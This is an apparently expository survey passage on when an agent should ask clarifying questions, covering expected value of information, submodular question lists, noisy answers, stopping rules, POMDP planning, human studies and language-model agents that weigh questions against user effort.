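When the agent counts losses, as in the booking example, a question's value is the average fall in expected loss from hearing the answer. If the agent books at once, it has a 1/2 chance of getting the date wrong and a 3/4 chance of getting the seat wrong, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 20 + 0.75 × 1 = 10.75 units. Once the traveller has named her date, the agent risks only a wrong seat, an expected loss of 0.75, so the date question is worth 10 units. If she names her seat instead, the agent must still guess the date, an expected loss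 of 10 units, so the seat question is worth only 0.75.

| Question | Options | Bits gained | Expected loss afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which seat? | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Is this booking right? | 2 | 0.54 | 8.125 | 2.625 |
| Which date? | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 10 |
| Which date and seat? | 8 | 3 | 0 | 10.75 |

An agent that chose questions by information gain would ask about the seat before the date, while one that chose by value would ask about the date first. Even proposing a single booking is worth more than asking about the seat, though it yields only about a quarter as many bits. If the traveller says no, four of the seven remaining intents have the other date, so the agent should switch to that date.

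The values of the date and seat questions add up to the value of the combined question because the two losses add and the date reveals nothing about the seat. No question can be worth more than 10.75 units here, since that is all the agent stands to lose.

### Why the value is never negative but can be zero

Leaving aside the time and effort it takes, a question cannot have negative value, because the agent can always ignore the answer. If the agent takes the action it would have taken without asking, that action's value, averaged over the possible answers, is the same as before. Choosing the best action for each answer does at least as well. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, derive this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of several maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

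A question has no value when the same action remains best whatever the user says. In the example of the two Sams, suppose that sending the draft to the wrong one causes a loss of 10 units. At even odds, the agent's expected loss is 5. If it asks whether the draft is for work, it will send the draft to the colleague after a yes and to the friend after a no. Its expected loss then falls to 2, so the question is worth 3 units.

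Now suppose the agent is already 90% confident that the user means the colleague, so its expected loss is 1. An answer of "no" would lower its confidence to 56%, but the colleague would still be the better choice. The agent would send the draft to the colleague after either answer, so the question is worth nothing, even though its expected information gain is 0.12 bits.

The same question can have value if the stakes change. Suppose sending the draft to the colleague when the user meant the friend caused a loss of 50 units instead of 10. A "no" would then make the agent switch, and the question would be worth 2.6 units, although the agent's belief and the 0.12 bits of information would be the same as before.

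The guarantee against negative value assumes that the agent's choice model is right. In the earlier example with equal losses of 10 units and 90% confidence, suppose the agent took every answer at face value, without allowing for the one in ten users who mean the colleague but say no. It would switch to the friend after a no, and its true expected loss would rise from 1 to 1.2. Asking would do harm even if it required no effort from the user.

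### What each further option is worth

Many clarifying questions show the user a few items and ask which she likes best. If she always picks the best one for her, the expected utility of the list is the average, over her possible intents, of the worth of the best item on it. The booking agent might list complete bookings and book whichever one she picks:

| Bookings shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
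|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value | 0 | 10 | 10.125 | 10.25 | 10.5 | 10.75 |

The figures assume that the agent chooses the bookings well, by including both dates and spreading the seats evenly between them. The second booking is worth 10 units because it lets the traveller correct the date. Each later booking adds just 0.125 units, because it helps only a traveller who wants that exact seat on that date.

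When users choose perfectly, the gain from adding a given item always shrinks as the list grows. The item helps only users who prefer it to everything already on the list. With a longer list, fewer users do, and those who do gain less over their best existing option. Mathematicians call this property submodularity.

A good list is not simply the items that look best individually. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, illustrate this with four laptops, which they score for battery life and processor speed:

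| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travelling executives who care only about battery life. A seller who could recommend only one laptop should choose B or C. But if the seller can show two, showing B and C gives each customer a laptop worth 0.6 to her, while showing A and D gives each customer one worth 1. When Viappiani and Boutilier add a third type of customer, who values both features about equally, A and D are still the best pair. Adding C raises expected utility by at most about 0.01.

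An agent with a large catalogue can build a list one item at a time, always adding the item that raises the expected utility most. With perfect answers, this reaches at least 75% of the best possible utility for two items, and at least 63% for a list of any length. In the laptop example with two types of customer, the agent would start with B or C and choose a pair with a utility of 0.8, compared with 1 for the best pair.

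### The best list to recommend and the best question to ask

An agent may show a user a list so that she can find something good on it, or so that it can learn from her choice and find her something better elsewhere. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that the best list of a given length for the first purpose is also a best list for the second.

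The proof starts with a question that asks the user to choose from any list of k items. It replaces each item with the one the agent would recommend from the whole catalogue if she chose it. The user can then pick the best recommendation for her, instead of receiving the one determined by her choice from the original list, so she does at least as well. No question can therefore be worth more than the best list of recommendations.

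A pair of options can be the best question without being the best pair to recommend. With two types of laptop customer, a customer's choice between any two of the four laptops reveals their type, so all six pairs are equally good questions, but only A and D are also the best pair to recommend.

The result also saves computation. The agent can find a list's value as a recommendation by considering only the items on it, whereas finding its value as a question requires searching the catalogue for the best item after every possible answer. For a catalogue of 1,000 items, this makes an exhaustive search for the best question about 1,000 times shorter.

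Cohn and colleagues extend the comparison to questions that don't list items, such as whether a fare is worth more than $200 to the user. They show that no question with k possible responses is worth more than the best question of the form "Which of these k actions is best?" In the booking example, "Thursday or Friday?" is worth 10 units, and so is a choice between a front aisle seat on Thursday and one on Friday. The theorem also implies that no question with four possible responses is worth more than the best list of four bookings, which is worth 10.25 units.

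The theorem limits what the agent may ask by the number of possible responses. Cohn and colleagues argue that much of the burden on the user comes from that number. But "Thursday or Friday?" is quicker to read than a choice between two complete itineraries, so the agent should prefer it when both questions are equally valuable.

### Several questions in a row

The value of information as defined here uses *one-step lookahead*, which assumes that the agent must act straight after the answer. Martin, Boutilier and colleagues note in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* that most methods for choosing questions make this simplification. When the agent can ask more than once, a question may be useful mainly because it prepares for the next one.

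Cohn and colleagues show that asking the user to compare individual actions is then no longer enough. Suppose the booking agent can ask three questions with two options each. Asking about the date, then "window or aisle?" and then "front or back?" would leave no uncertainty and be worth the full 10.75 units.

Comparisons between two complete bookings do less well. One comparison can settle the date. But if the agent then offers a front window seat or a front aisle seat, a traveller who wants to sit at the back has no reason to prefer either. If she picks the first option in such cases, two comparisons can identify two of the four seats, but the agent can't tell the other two apart. Its expected loss is 0.25, so the series is worth 10.5.

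"Window or aisle?" works better because each answer stands for a group of bookings. Cohn and colleagues prove that questions asking which of k groups contains the best action are always sufficient, however many questions the agent can ask. They also show that planning a series of n such questions amounts to choosing one list of kⁿ actions. For instance, planning the three questions about the flight amounts to choosing a list of eight bookings.

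### What noisy answers change

When users make mistakes, a longer list can be worth less than a shorter one. Viappiani and Boutilier analyse a model in which the user picks each inferior option with the same small probability, so her total chance of a mistake rises with the length of the list. Suppose that probability is 2% in the booking example:

| List | Chance of a mistake | Bits gained | Expected loss afterwards | Value |
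|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dates | 2% | 0.86 | 1.15 | 9.60 |
| Eight bookings | 14% | 2.02 | 1.72 | 9.03 |

The list of eight gives more than twice as many bits but is worth less, because the chance of a wrong date rises from 2% to 8%. The two lists would be worth the same if the traveller picked each wrong option about 1.1% of the time.

Under this kind of noise, the best list to recommend is still among the best lists to ask about, provided the agent may use fewer than k options. Without noise, this condition is unnecessary because an extra option can't do any harm.

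For the logit model, Viappiani and Boutilier prove a weaker result. The best list to recommend may not be the best to ask about, but its expected utility is at most slightly below what the best question could achieve. The gap is at most 0.28/β units for two options, 0.46/β for three and about 0.97/β for eight, where β is the user's reliability. If β were 1 in the booking example, the gap for a list of eight would be less than one unit.

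The gap is small because the mistakes users make most often tend to matter least. Viappiani and Boutilier give three examples with β set to 3:

| Worth of the two options | Chance of a mistake | Average loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.99 | 49% | 0.005 |
| 0.66 and 0.33 | 27% | 0.089 |
| 1 and 0 | 5% | 0.047 |

The average loss is greatest when the options differ moderately, because a user who has to guess between nearly equal options loses little.

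Very noisy answers can still make a question worthless. In another of their examples, the agent can ask about any of the ten pairs formed from five items. If answers are perfect, every question has some value, and the best is worth 0.124. The best is worth only 0.020 when answers are very noisy, and five of the questions are worth nothing. The answers to those five still contain some information, but never enough to change the agent's recommendation.

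### The case for information gain

An agent can calculate information gain without knowing how good each action would be. This helps when the later task is unknown, as when an assistant is getting to know a new user who has not yet asked for anything. Lindley's scientist is in a similar position.

Information gain can also be seen as a special case of value. Suppose the agent's final act is to state a probability for each intent, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. The agent does best by reporting its belief honestly, and its expected score is then minus the entropy of that belief. The value of a question is the expected rise in this score, which equals the information gain in bits. José Bernardo made this connection in his 1979 paper *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. An agent scored this way should ask about the seat first.

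Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, study *entropy pursuit*, the policy of always asking the question with the highest information gain. If the noise doesn't depend on the user's preferences and the agent can construct suitable options, this policy gains as much information over a whole series of questions as any policy could, so the agent can look only one step ahead without losing information. Cohn and colleagues point out that choosing each question by its immediate value offers no such guarantee.

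Pallone and colleagues compared entropy pursuit with a *knowledge-gradient* policy, which is closer to the value of information. After each answer, the agent predicts which of two randomly chosen items the user would prefer. The knowledge-gradient policy picks the question that most reduces the chance of a wrong prediction. The items were 13,108 physics papers. In the main comparison, the simulated users gave their true preference 70% of the time and otherwise picked at random from the list.

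Each policy did slightly better by its own measure, including when the researchers varied the noise and the agent's initial knowledge. Entropy pursuit also needed much less computation. For two-option questions, it could consider 149 papers in the computing time the knowledge-gradient policy needed to consider 15. Pallone and colleagues therefore recommend entropy pursuit in practice.

The booking example shows why this finding may not apply to other tasks. The simulated agent had to predict choices between random pairs of papers, and every wrong prediction counted the same. No part of the user's preferences was like the flight date, where a mistake is twenty times as serious as one about the seat. An agent has less to gain from considering value when all mistakes are about equally serious.

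The policies differed in how many options they favoured. Three options always looked better than two when measured by entropy. With a 70% chance of a true answer, going from two to three options raises the maximum gain from 0.39 to 0.66 bits. But under the knowledge-gradient policy, predictions improved faster with two options when answers were very noisy or the agent already knew a good deal. Three options did better only when there was little noise and the agent started out knowing little. The test may have favoured two options somewhat, because the predictions were also about pairs.

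Pallone and colleagues warn that their model probably overstates the value of long lists, because it assumes that adding options doesn't change the chance of a true answer. They expect real answers to get worse as the list grows, and in the extreme to contain no useful information. They therefore advise against using entropy pursuit to choose the number of options, though they recommend it for choosing which options to show.

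Supporters of value can reply that an agent usually knows something about its later task. If it expects several kinds of request, it can calculate a question's value for each and weight these values by how likely each request is. It also doesn't always need someone to specify how good each outcome is. Martin and colleagues train neural networks on records of past sessions to predict how a user will answer and how satisfied she will be with the final recommendation. The agent can then estimate a question's value without an explicit model of her preferences, though it needs records of many earlier sessions with some measure of how well they turned out.

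Without such records, rough figures may be enough. The date question is worth half the harm a wrong date would do, and the seat question is worth three quarters of the harm a wrong seat would do. The agent should therefore ask about the date first if a wrong date would do more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrong seat. It can be fairly sure whether this is true without knowing either harm exactly.

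## Weighing value against cost, and when to stop

Suppose answering a question takes the traveller 0.5 units of effort plus 0.1 for each option, measured in the same units as the losses from a bad booking. The agent can compare questions by subtracting the effort from the value, or by dividing the value by the effort. It can also set a limit on effort and ask the most valuable question within that limit.

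| Question | Options | Value | Cost | Net value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which seat? | 4 | 0.75 | 0.9 | −0.15 | 0.83 |
| Is this booking right? | 2 | 2.625 | 0.7 | 1.925 | 3.75 |
| Which date? | 2 | 10 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 14.3 |
| Which date and seat? | 8 | 10.75 | 1.3 | 9.45 | 8.3 |

The combined question has the greatest net value, but the date question has by far the greatest value per unit of cost. With a budget of 1 unit the agent would ask about the date, and with 1.3 or more it would ask the combined question. Net value and the ratio always give the same result on whether a question is worth asking, because a ratio below one means that its cost exceeds its value, as is the case for the seat question.

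The combined question saves 0.75 units more than the date question but has six more options, so its net value is greater only if each option costs less than 0.125 units. The fixed cost doesn't affect this comparison because the agent incurs it once either way. If the agent lists complete bookings, each one after the second is also worth 0.125 units, so the agent should list all eight if an option costs less than that and only two if it costs more.

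At 0.1 per option, the combined question's net value is only 0.15 units higher than the date question's, and small errors can reverse the result. If the traveller picks each wrong option 2% of the time, as in the earlier example of noisy answers, the date question nets 8.90 units and the combined question 7.73. Asking for the day and the seat separately in one message, with six options in all, is better than either, with a net value of 9.65 when answers are perfect.

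### When each rule is right

Net value is the right rule when the agent is choosing one question for one task and nothing else competes for the user's effort. Its weakness is that the agent must put a number on that effort. If the traveller's effort were worth twice as much, the six extra options would reduce net value by 1.2 units, and the date question would have the higher net value.

The ratio ranks questions in the same order whatever her effort is worth, because changing that figure scales every ratio by the same factor. It is the right rule when the agent has more good uses for her effort than her limit allows. Suppose the traveller will put up with 9.1 units of questions this year and takes thirteen trips. The agent can ask about the date every time and save her 130 units, or ask the combined question on seven trips and save her 75.25. If she takes only seven trips, the combined question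 is better, because asking about the date each time would save 70 units and leave almost half of the allowance unused.

A budget works well when the user has a hard limit, such as a traveller with ten seconds before she boards. But the agent then ignores how much effort it asks of her within that limit. If there were enough time, it would ask the seat question after the date question, even though the answer isn't worth the effort of giving it.

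Filling a budget by taking the questions with the best ratios first can go badly wrong. Suppose the budget is 1.3 units and the agent can ask the combined question or a trivial one that uses 0.1 units and saves 1. The trivial question has the better ratio (10 against 8.3), so the agent asks it first, and then too little of the budget is left for the combined question.

### A theorem about stopping

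An agent that can ask several questions needs to know when to stop. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, which may reflect the time it takes, how many similar questions the user has already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret. They subtract this cost from the expected information gain and prove that a robot should stop if and only if this difference is negative for every question it could ask next.

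The proof considers any longer series of questions. The information from the whole series is a sum:

total gain = gain(Q₁) + gain(Q₂ | A₁) + gain(Q₃ | A₁, A₂) + …

Here Q₁ is the first question, A₁ is its answer, and gain(Q₂ | A₁) is what the second question adds on average once the robot has that answer. Bıyık and colleagues then use submodularity, the property of diminishing returns described earlier for lists. A question asked later adds no more on average than it would have if asked first, because its answer partly repeats what the robot already knows. So if no question is worth its cost now, no question in the series is either, and adding more only increases the loss.

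The converse is easier to show. If a question's gain is at least as large as its cost, asking it and then stopping is at least as good as stopping immediately.

Diminishing returns do not hold for every kind of observation. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a counterexample, and *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) gives another, in which the quantity to predict is the sum of two unknown numbers plus some noise. Learning the first number makes the second more informative. Both papers also prove that diminishing returns hold if the observations are independent once the target is known. For a clarifying agent, this means that a user's mistakes on one question must not affect her mistakes on the next, a condition that fails if she habitually taps the top option.

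### Does it cover questions that depend on earlier answers?

The proof has a gap for agents that choose each question based on the answers so far, as most do. It compares averages over all the earlier answers, but these agents can ask a question after one answer and skip it after another.

Suppose one intent has a probability of 0.9, and 1,024 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The agent can ask any yes-or-no question, the user always answers correctly, and each question costs 0.5 bits. Asking "Is it the likely one?" first has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. No other first question has a higher expected gain, because one of its two answers always has a probability of 0.1 or less. Since 0.47 is less than 0.5, the agent should stop, according to the theorem.

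But an agent could ask this question anyway and continue only after a "no". It would then have 1,024 equally likely intents left, which ten more questions can narrow to one. Each of those questions yields one bit of information at a cost of half a bit.

| | After "yes" | After "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Questions asked | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Cost in bits | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

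The plan removes all 1.47 bits of the agent's initial uncertainty at an average cost of 1 bit, so its net gain is about 0.47 bits, compared with zero for stopping.

The proof fails at the step that uses diminishing returns. One of the questions splits the 1,024 unlikely intents in half by asking whether the user wants one of the first 512. Asked at the start, it gains 0.29 bits. Asked after the first answer, it gains 1 bit if that answer was "no" and nothing if it was "yes", an average of 0.1 bits. The average has fallen, as the proof requires, but the agent can skip the question after a "yes" and ask it only when it gains 1 bit. If the agent had to commit to all eleven questions in advance, the total cost would be 5.5 bits for a gain of 1.47 bits, and stopping would be right. The theorem holds for lists of questions that the agent fixes beforehand, but not in general for questions that depend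 on earlier answers.

The proof would need *adaptive submodularity*. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) defines this as the property that the expected benefit of a further test never increases as observations come in, whatever they are. Information gain lacks this property because a surprising answer can make the next question more useful. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) both acknowledge that the usual guarantees for choosing one question at a time do not hold when the questions depend on earlier answers.

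In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed such a guarantee for information gain. They withdrew it in the follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, saying that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular. Yet they kept the stopping theorem, whose proof also relies on adaptive submodularity.

An agent that follows the theorem may stop too soon, but it never asks a question that isn't worth asking. In the test case, it identifies the right first question, and its only mistake is not asking it.

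The rule is also safe in some cases. Statisticians call a stopping problem *monotone* if, once the next observation is not worth its cost, no later one will be, whatever the results. Looking one step ahead is then optimal, at least when the number of observations is limited. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) traces the use of this condition to work by Chow and Robbins in the early 1960s. Since a yes-or-no answer gives at most 1 bit, an agent restricted to such questions can safely stop if each costs more than that. If each costs half a bit, the agent has to consider whether a surprising answer could make a later question worth asking.

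Bıyık and colleagues also tested the rule in simulation. Their cost favoured pairs of movements that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. They tuned a constant in this cost on 100 simulated users so that the robot would stop once its learning had levelled off. With 100 new users, stopping by the rule gave a near-optimal total of information minus cost in all four environments. This is good evidence that the rule works when questions become steadily less useful. None of the tests involved a single likely intent with a long tail of rare ones, so they did not cover the rule's weak point.

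Because the rule counts bits, it can also lead an agent to ask questions whose answers matter little. If a bit counts as one unit, the booking agent following the rule would ask about the seat, at a net loss of 0.15 units.

### A safe default can hide the value of asking

Scoring questions by the value of information instead of bits does not solve the problem. Suppose the traveller can choose a flexible ticket, worth 0.6 to her whenever she wants to travel, or one of four cheap fares, one for each morning and evening of Thursday and Friday. One of the cheap fares is worth 1 to her and the other three are worth nothing. The agent considers all four equally likely to be the right one.

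If the agent asks "Thursday or Friday?", two fares remain. Picking either would be worth 0.5 on average, less than the flexible ticket's 0.6, so the agent would book the flexible ticket after either answer and the question is worth nothing. The same is true of "Morning or evening?" But the two answers together identify the right fare and raise the outcome from 0.6 to 1, so asking both questions is worth 0.4, even though an agent that uses one-step lookahead would ask neither.

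A single question with four options is also worth 0.4, and the same agent easily finds it. Longer lists of options can therefore help an agent that doesn't plan ahead, and failing to plan hurts agents most when they are limited to two options.

Some yes-or-no questions do have value here. "Do you want Thursday morning?" has a one in four chance of a yes, which would improve the outcome by 0.4, so the question is worth 0.1. But if each question carries a penalty of 0.15, this one isn't worth asking either. The agent still books the flexible ticket, even though asking about the day and then the time would give a net gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

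*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives a similar case with six uncertain outcomes and a safe one. The user values two neighbouring outcomes among the six at between 0.9 and 1 each, but the system does not know which two. She values the other four at no more than 0.1 each, and the safe outcome at between 0.7 and 0.8. For each neighbouring pair, the system can make a decision that leads to one outcome or the other with equal probability. If it chooses the right pair, this decision is worth 0.95 on average, compared with 0.75 for the safe outcome.

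The system can ask whether the user values a given outcome at less than 0.9. Even the most helpful answer leaves two candidate pairs, and guessing between them is worth 0.725, which is less than the safe outcome. Any one question asked alone therefore has zero value, but two or three together identify the pair and gain 0.2. Boutilier deducts 0.02 for each question, so the series would clearly be worth asking if the answers were perfect.

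### Planning the whole series

Boutilier's remedy is to value a question by the best plan that could follow it. He treats the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its environment. The hidden state is what the user wants, which stays the same throughout. At each step the system either asks a question, which changes only its belief, or makes a final decision, which ends the process. The value V of a belief is the larger of two quantities:

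- the expected worth of the best final decision now
- for the best question, −cost + Σ P(answer) × V(belief after that answer)

The second quantity contains V again, so the agent has to work backwards from the end. (Boutilier also discounts later steps, which this version leaves out.)

With the four fares and a cost of 0.15 per question, knowing the right fare is worth 1. When two fares remain, taking the flexible ticket is worth 0.6 and asking once more is worth 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so the value at that point is 0.85. At the start, the flexible ticket is also worth 0.6, but asking about the day is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the agent should ask. The agent stops as soon as a final decision is worth more than any question, so it doesn't need a separate stopping rule.

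Planning a series of questions is difficult because there are so many possible sequences of questions and answers. With ten possible yes-or-no questions, each step has 20 combinations of question and answer, so three steps give 8,000 sequences and ten steps give about 10 trillion. Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best adaptive series is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

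In Boutilier's version, the user's preferences vary continuously, and so do the questions, which ask how she compares an outcome with a gamble at some probability. The description of the belief about her preferences can double in length after each unreliable answer, so he computes approximate values in advance. On a 2002 desktop computer, this took about 3.3 hours, after a short initial phase, for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. A problem with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions took about 38 hours (240,000 updates at 0.57 seconds each). Choosing a question during the conversation then took only hundredths of a second.

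The system usually asked few questions, and in the case with the safe outcome it found series of questions that one-step lookahead misses. But Boutilier reports that it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximate values were too loose. Sometimes it kept asking after it had enough information to decide. He describes the experiments as preliminary. A modern computer would cut the computing time considerably, but the number of sequences would still grow just as quickly.

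Many researchers have therefore looked only one question ahead. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) says the best policy is very difficult to compute and chooses each question by its immediate value. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) also chooses questions this way, and suggests that their immediate value can signal when to stop. In the flexible ticket example, that signal would come before the first question. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) proves that choosing one question at a time does nearly as well as the best series of questions, but the proof assumes that its model's entropy has diminishing returns.

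*Preference Construction* (2025) uses an intermediate approach called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each question, the system samples possible continuations from its current belief to estimate how good each possible next question is. This concentrates computation on futures that could follow from the conversation so far. The system is designed to reduce uncertainty over a set number of rounds, so it would need a different objective to decide when an answer no longer matters.

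A different stopping rule avoids the trap without planning ahead. In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) choose the question with the highest immediate value but stop only when the expected loss from the current recommendation falls below a threshold. With the flexible ticket the expected loss is 0.4, so an agent with a threshold of 0.1 would keep asking. However, the rule doesn't account for the effort the questions take. If the user cannot answer any of them usefully, the loss never falls and the agent never stops.

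The expected loss is more useful as an upper limit, because it equals the value of learning the user's intent perfectly, and no series of questions can be worth more than that. If it is smaller than the lowest cost of any question, the agent can act at once. If some question has a positive net value by itself, the agent can ask it. The agent has to look further ahead only when neither condition holds. With the flexible ticket, the limit is 0.4 and a question costs 0.15, so the agent should check at least pairs of questions before it gives up on asking.

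### Do people ask in this way?

In *Act or Clarify*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask for clarification when they stand to lose a lot by acting without it. In their first experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The customer was either almost certain to want one category, such as soft drinks, or equally likely to want either of two. Each category contained either two or four drinks. Participants could list everything, list one category, or ask what the customer wanted.

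When there were many drinks, participants asked for clarification more often if they were unsure of the customer's preference. When there were few, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they dealt with it by listing all the drinks. A question is less useful when it is easy to give an adequate answer without asking.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, the same quantity as the expected loss above. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly as the regret of the best available answer increases:

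P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

A correct short answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and listing everything is worth somewhat less than 1. Fitting the model to the data gave τ = 3.6 and c = 0.18, with estimates of how costly participants found the full list and how unsure they were. Putting these averages into the formula gives the following chances of asking:

| Customer's preference | Few drinks | Many drinks |
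|---|---|---|
| One category very likely | 44% | 49% |
| Both equally likely | 44% | 62% |

The model predicted how often participants asked, and it fitted the data better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the burden of a long answer. But the predicted rate of asking rises only gradually as people have more to lose, and it starts at about a third when they have nothing to lose. People therefore tend towards the rational rule without following it strictly.

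In the second experiment, 120 participants read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each of several actions. The rating for asking a clarifying question rose by about 20 points when there were two cabinets instead of one, or a similarly small doubt, and stayed level with a third possibility. The stakes mattered much less. When a mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking rose by only 4.5 points and the rating for acting at once fell by 6.6.

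The situations were imagined, so neither asking nor making a mistake had real consequences. Tsvilodub and colleagues also varied only the consequences of not asking. They suggest that c might represent the burden of asking, including delay and the risk of looking incompetent, but they did not vary it. The experiments support half of the rule, that people respond to uncertainty and to how bad a mistake would be. It remains open whether people also ask less when a question is more of a burden.

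### Whose loss does the agent average?

The value of a question is an average over everything the user might want. If one traveller's wishes vary from trip to trip, her good and bad bookings may even out. But when an agent serves many people, the average is over different users, and those with unusual wishes can get a bad booking every time.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse this problem for chatbots that fill in details their users leave out. In their model, a task has n details, each with two possible values, and users fall into two groups with opposite tastes. Each user departs from her group on any given detail with probability p. The chatbot asks about k details and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, her utility is

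n − k − B

so answering one question costs her as much as one wrong detail.

In the simplest case, there are eight details, nine in ten users belong to the majority group, and all users want exactly what their group wants. One question then reveals a user's group and therefore everything they want.

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Ask one question | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

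The chatbot maximises the average by asking nothing, which leaves every detail wrong for the minority. Asking raises the average only if the task has more than ten details, because the gain for one user in ten must outweigh the effort for all ten. Park and colleagues prove more generally that, for some numbers of details, asking nothing is best on average however consistent the groups are.

To give more weight to users who do badly, they raise each user's utility to the power 1 − γ (gamma), take the average, and divide by 1 − γ. When γ is zero, this is the ordinary average. As γ grows, the result depends more on the worst-off users. In the example, the chatbot should ask its question once γ exceeds about 0.21, a mild aversion to inequality.

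If users sometimes depart from their group, the best number of questions can rise with aversion (γ) and then fall back to zero. Whatever the chatbot asks, there may be some user for whom every remaining guess is wrong, and her utility is then n − k − (n − k) = 0. Each further question leaves the chatbot fewer guesses, which makes it easier to get them all wrong.

This result depends on a high penalty for each question, as Park and colleagues' test on real preferences shows. They used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counted each person's top two as liked, and simulated a system that asks about some kinds and guesses the rest. The penalty for a question was 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four for the ordinary average, nine when γ was 5, and all ten when γ was 10. Asking everything protects the worst-off users here because a user who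 answers all ten questions still has a utility of 7.

The sushi data also show why looking only one step ahead can fail. Asking one or two questions did not raise average utility, but asking three did, and four were best. A system that judged the first question by its immediate effect would have asked none. A different order of questions might have raised utility sooner, since the researchers chose theirs to maximise information gain rather than utility.

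The model assumes that a question takes the same effort from every user, which Park and colleagues list as a limitation. Someone who reads slowly or in a second language needs more effort for each one. If her tastes are also unusual, questions help her most, but a long list of them also burdens her most. Average estimates of a question's effort and value would therefore both be too low for her.

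## Language-model agents that weigh questions against effort

An assistant that runs on a language model starts with a sentence such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?" It has to work out the possible intents and their probabilities, the loss from each mistake, and the answers the user would give, all of which the booking agent in the earlier examples was given. Two systems from 2026 do this during the conversation, without special training. Dong and colleagues published theirs in January, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) in September.

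### How a language model supplies the numbers

| Quantity | January agent | REVOIR |
|---|---|---|
| Possible intents | A given list, such as 100 animals | Five that the model writes |
| Belief | Probabilities that the model states | Scores from 0 to 10, rescaled to add up to one |
| Questions to compare | A few drafts | Five drafts |
| User's answers | A prediction for each intent | One simulated reply for each intent |
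| Worth of an action | The reward the task defines | The model's score for a draft answer under each intent |
| User cost | A fixed charge per question | A charge for words above a limit |

Suppose REVOIR considers three versions of the film: the 1947 original, the 1994 remake and a 1973 television film. The model scores how well each fits the conversation as 6, 3 and 1, and these scores become probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Naming the 1947 actor is worth 1 to a user who means the original and 0 to a user who means another version, so answering at once has an expected value of 0.6.

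The model then drafts a question, "Which version do you mean?", and simulates the reply of a user with each intent. After each reply it rescores the intents, writes the answer it would now give and scores that answer. If every reply makes the user's intent clear, the agent can expect an outcome of 1 after asking, so the question is worth 0.4. The agent values its other draft questions in the same way, and asks the most valuable one if its value outweighs the effort of answering it.

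Any of these estimates can be wrong. The list of intents leaves out a 1959 television broadcast, so the broadcast starts with zero probability. REVOIR can generate new intents after each reply, so it may recover from the omission. The January agent chooses from a fixed list, which suits a guessing game but not an ordinary request.

Rescaled scores also tend to spread probability too evenly across the intents. If the model gives one intent 10 out of 10 and four others 5 each, the first gets a probability of only one third, even if the model's own text treats it as almost certain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer scores because the probability a language model assigns to a sentence often depends on irrelevant details such as typos and length. Dong and colleagues have the model state probabilities directly, then check whether it is right as often as those probabilities imply. The model did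 reasonably well on this check when guessing animals and worse when diagnosing diseases.

When the January agent simulates an answer, it prompts the model to restate its probabilities instead of applying Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs after each possible answer average out to the belief before the question, which is why a question can never have negative value. Restated probabilities need not average out this way. If the model becomes more confident whatever the answer, even an irrelevant question will look valuable.

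REVOIR simulates one reply per intent, so its simulated answers are probably more consistent than real ones, and its calculation barely accounts for users who want the same thing but answer differently. A question that people find hard to answer can then score as well as an easy one. REVOIR's scores for its own draft answers can also be too high, because the model has no reference answer to check them against and may give a fluent but wrong answer the top score.

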